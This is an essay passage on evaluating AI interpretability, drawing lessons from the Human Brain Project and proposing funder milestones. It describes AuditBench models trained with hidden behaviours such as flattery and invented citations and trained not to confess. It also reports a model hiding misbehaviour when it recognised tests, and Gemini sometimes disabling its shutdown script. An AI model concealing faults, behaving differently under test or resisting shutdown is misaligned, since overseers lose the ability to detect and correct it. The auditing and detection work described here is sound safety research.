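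The other methods also produced results that looked like neuroscience. Some transistors switched on more often when the last dot drawn on the screen had a particular brightness, as neurons in the visual system might, although Jonas and Kording knew that these transistors had no direct connection with brightness. The average activity of each region had rhythms like brain waves, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. When they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. Those matches were real, but they did not reveal how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends numbers to an arithmetic unit and stores the result, which most electrical engineering students learn.

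Jonas and Kording acknowledge that chips and brains are very different. They studied the chip only as it started up three games, and say that the damage experiment might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single sum. But one counterexample is enough to refute the idea that complete data must lead to understanding. Neuroscientists have had a similar experience with brains. Ba (2025) writes in *Mechanistic Interpretability* that neuroscientists became much better at recording brain activity over the past decade, but still lack a theory of how it produces intelligent behaviour.

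The result matters for AI because interpretability researchers use some of the same methods. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe is essentially the same as a technique neuroscientists use to read brain scans. Switching off part of a model to see what breaks is a version of the damage experiment, and labelling a feature by the texts that activate it is the same method Jonas and Kording used with brightness.

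But methods have improved since 2017. Researchers now often use an explanation to predict the effect of a specific change inside the model, then make the change. Anthropic's team did this when it replaced Texas with California inside the model, and the model answered "Sacramento". Lindsay had recommended this kind of check for neuroscience, and suggested that neuroscientists try their methods on artificial neural networks before trusting them on brains.

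Jonas and Kording want scientists to practise on systems whose workings are known, so that they can check whether a method finds the right answer. But Lindsay worries that researchers who know the answer will steer towards it without noticing, or will design methods that find only the kind of answer they expect. Having one team plant a fault in an AI model and another look for it avoids most of this problem, because the team that is looking doesn't know the answer.

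### Searching for planted faults

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) produced 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flattered every user, while others favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions or invented citations. The team also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model, using one of several sets of tools, and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The agent made 16 attempts per model with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of the ten guesses was right.

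The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. A second AI system wrote many varied openings, which the model continued as plain text without the usual chat format. These continuations often included information that the model did not give when answering as an assistant.

Tools that read or altered the model's internals did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on the models trained most effectively not to confess. A steering vector meant to make models more honest cut the overall rate to 22.3%, and it often misled the agent by making models admit to faults they did not have.

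These results may understate what the tools can do, because the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that often used them badly. Stronger agents or human experts might get more out of them. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, because the narrow training used to plant them can leave readable traces inside a model.

A lie-detection contest in July 2026 had a similar result. Nineteen teams built detectors, some using only the conversation and some also using the model's internals. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, led for most of the month. Its *Aletheia Retrospective* reports that the group's best detector scored 0.926 without the internals and 0.945 with them, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After the contest the group tested five of its probes on a much wider collection of lies. Each probe worked very well on some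 data sets but did worse than chance on at least one, rating lies as more honest than true statements.

The two results show that researchers can't assume an advantage from access to a model's internals, although it can help. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised its tests, a steering vector revealed misbehaviour that its answers had hidden. The results also show that researchers now have a way to measure the advantage. The HBP's modellers never had such a measure, because nobody can plant a known fault in a person's brain and ask the modellers to find it.

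### Cheap experiments, private money and a moving target

Experiments on AI models also take much less time and effort than experiments on brains. In about a month, two EleutherAI researchers and their AI coding agents tried around 290 versions of their detectors. The Blue Brain team had to record from slices of rat brain to check one prediction about calcium. Interpretability researchers should therefore be able to reject bad ideas sooner, if they run the experiments that could show the ideas are bad.

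Interpretability also has many competing groups. Wiblin wrote in 2025 that mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Several companies and universities study AI models and, unlike the HBP's modellers, they can check one another's methods on models that anyone can download.

A privately funded company can drop a failing approach without renegotiating a ten-year agreement, and if it is wrong it mostly loses its own money. But it does not have to publish its budget or the results of its reviews. Neuroscientists could petition the Commission, which had to answer them, and outsiders could follow the HBP's changing goals in public documents. Anthropic's critics have no comparable authority to appeal to. Failure could also do more harm in interpretability. Nobody was relying on the simulated brain that the HBP failed to deliver, but a company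 that wrongly believed it had scanned a model for dangerous faults might release a model it would otherwise have held back.

In interpretability, the object of study also keeps changing. The human brain was the same in 2023 as in 2013, so an atlas of it stays useful. Companies replace their AI models within months, and a dictionary of features describes only the model it came from. Even EleutherAI's simple probe had to be fitted separately to each family of models. Methods may carry over better than findings, but a ten-year plan to explain one model would make little sense.

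These differences make interpretability more likely to succeed than the HBP's simulation was, and they make its claims easier to check. But the similarities, especially vague goals and self-assessment, could still let people work for years without finding out that they are not succeeding.

### What funders could ask for

The HBP opened its platforms on time, but its managers could change or drop the vaguer goals. An interpretability funder could therefore ask for at least one milestone that an outsider could check. A count of features would not qualify, because nobody knows how many are enough.

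Funders could also require a comparison with methods that ignore the model's internals. Google DeepMind researchers, for example, wanted to know why the company's Gemini model sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. Before trying more complicated tools, they read Gemini's written reasoning. Gemini seemed confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. Once they stated clearly that the shutdown did, Gemini always allowed it.

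Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, already asks for such comparisons. In its 2026 call for research on deceptive AI, it offered grants of $300,000 to $1 million for tools that outperform methods without access to a model's internal numbers. It would not fund work on sparse autoencoders unless the work tested whether they helped detect or reduce deception, and it welcomed some negative results.

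Outside judges are the best protection against self-assessment. The organisers of the lie-detection contest funded by Schmidt Sciences kept the final test data secret and offered prizes only to teams that beat all four baseline methods. Stefan Theil made a similar point about the HBP in Scientific American, contrasting its conflicts of interest with the competitive peer review behind American brain research grants.

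Paying in stages helps only if the funder has decided beforehand what would justify the next payment. The HBP had a review before each grant and still received money until 2023, partly because its goals changed. Schmidt Sciences described its call as a pilot and said that "signs of meaningful progress" could lead to a much larger investment, but the call does not define those signs. A funder could avoid this problem by publishing its criteria for further funding along with the call.

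Funding several approaches at once lets a funder compare them and makes it less painful to stop one. The funder should also say in advance when it will stop funding an approach. Google DeepMind's team does this on a small scale by letting researchers extend an unsuccessful exploration only once. The HBP's funders never said at what point they would give up on the simulated brain, so the project's leaders could keep promising it after the reviewers had asked them to be realistic.

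### A test for "most model problems"

Amodei's 2027 goal, that interpretability can "reliably detect most model problems", could become a milestone like this:

By the end of 2027, an outside organisation will prepare and shuffle 80 models, 40 with one planted fault each and 40 with none. A team with full access to the models' internals will examine them all. It will correctly describe the fault in at least 36 of the 40 faulty models, with one guess for each, and report a fault in no more than four of the others. A second team with the same time and computing budget will examine the same models only by conversing with them.

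Researchers already like this kind of test. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* reports that participants proposed about 30 ways to evaluate lie detectors and voted on which would build the most trust. They gave the highest rating to a contest in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret deceptive task and another tries to catch it.

Finding 36 faults out of 40 is a success rate of 90%, but the team might have been lucky. A standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well:

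(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.9, n = 40 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range is (0.948 ± 0.105) ÷ 1.096, or about 77% to 96%. The pass mark is 36 because that is the lowest score for which the whole range lies above three quarters. If "most" only meant more than half, a pass mark of 27 would be enough.

The table adds an invented but plausible result for each of the other two measures.

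| Measure | Result | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found with access to the internals | 36 of 40 | 90% | 77% to 96% |
| False alarms on models with no planted fault | 4 of 40 | 10% | 4% to 23% |
| Faults found through conversation alone | 30 of 40 | 75% | 60% to 86% |

A false-alarm rate of 10% matters a lot if serious faults are rare. Suppose one model in 20 has one. Out of 1,000 models, 50 would be faulty. The team would find 45 of them but would also raise 95 false alarms among the other 950, so only about a third of its warnings would be right.

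The advantage over conversation alone is six models, and how convincing that is depends on how much the two teams' findings overlap. If the team with access found everything the other team found and six more, the chance of such a one-sided result by luck would be about 3%. If it found eight the other team missed but missed two the other team found, the chance would be about 11%, too high for most scientists to accept as proof. The judges should therefore publish the result for each model as well as the totals.

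The organisers would also have to choose the faults carefully. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest, and the groups differed in how the team had trained the models. The pass mark means little unless they fix a mixture of training methods in advance. If the 40 models shared only ten kinds of fault, the real uncertainty would be larger than the table shows. Some "clean" models might also have faults that nobody planted, so someone would need to check the false alarms by hand.

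One failure should not end a programme, because a team whose true success rate was 90% would find 36 or more faults only about 63% of the time. It would fall short twice in a row, with new models each time, about 14% of the time. A reasonable rule would be to stop funding a method if it fails two rounds or does not beat conversation alone in either. The money could then go to another approach to interpretability.

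### Objections

People can game milestones. Google DeepMind's researchers cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. The lie-detection contest had several examples within a month. The organisers disqualified an early leader for using a stronger AI judge than the rules allowed, and one of the two practice data sets was so easy that a baseline method had almost solved it by the start.

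Detectors can also score well for the wrong reason. EleutherAI took 120 trivia questions, half of which a model could answer, and paired each with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply was a lie for the questions the model could answer, but the wording gave no clue which those were. Three AI judges still scored between 0.66 and 0.76, apparently because if one model can answer a question, others usually can too. A judge that relies on this overlap would be much less useful when a model lied about its own plans.

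Organisers can reduce gaming by keeping the planted faults secret and changing them every round, so a public set such as AuditBench can be used for practice but not for the final test. They can't guarantee that planted faults resemble those that arise by accident. When a company discovers a real fault in a released model, it could give the model to teams that haven't heard about the discovery and see whether their tools find the fault. Such cases would be fewer but would provide a useful check on the planted ones.

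The other objection is that this much caution would deprive long-term work of funding. A commenter on Google DeepMind's essay asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to explain how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and being limited to plans that would work within ten years. Google DeepMind's team conceded that short deadlines might cause the field to miss its most important insights, and its members disagree about how much undirected research to do. They also report that Jack Lindsey, who leads a team at Anthropic, finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not much help during the research. His experience deserves some weight because his team produced the steering result on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

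The objection is a good reason not to tie all the funding to tests like the one above. A funder could set aside a fixed share for exploratory work and judge it differently, for example by whether the researchers made a surprising prediction that others then confirmed. Nobody knows how large the share should be. Google DeepMind's team expects that even without encouragement, researchers will do more curiosity-driven work than is ideal, because they enjoy it.

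Setting money aside would not remove the incentive to exaggerate. If one funder rewards a grand vision, as the Commission did in 2010, and another asks for a modest, checkable milestone, ambitious researchers will apply to the first. But the HBP gives little support for leaving long-term projects untested. It had ten years of funding, yet in the first year its leaders cut cognitive neuroscience and kept the plan for a simulated brain.
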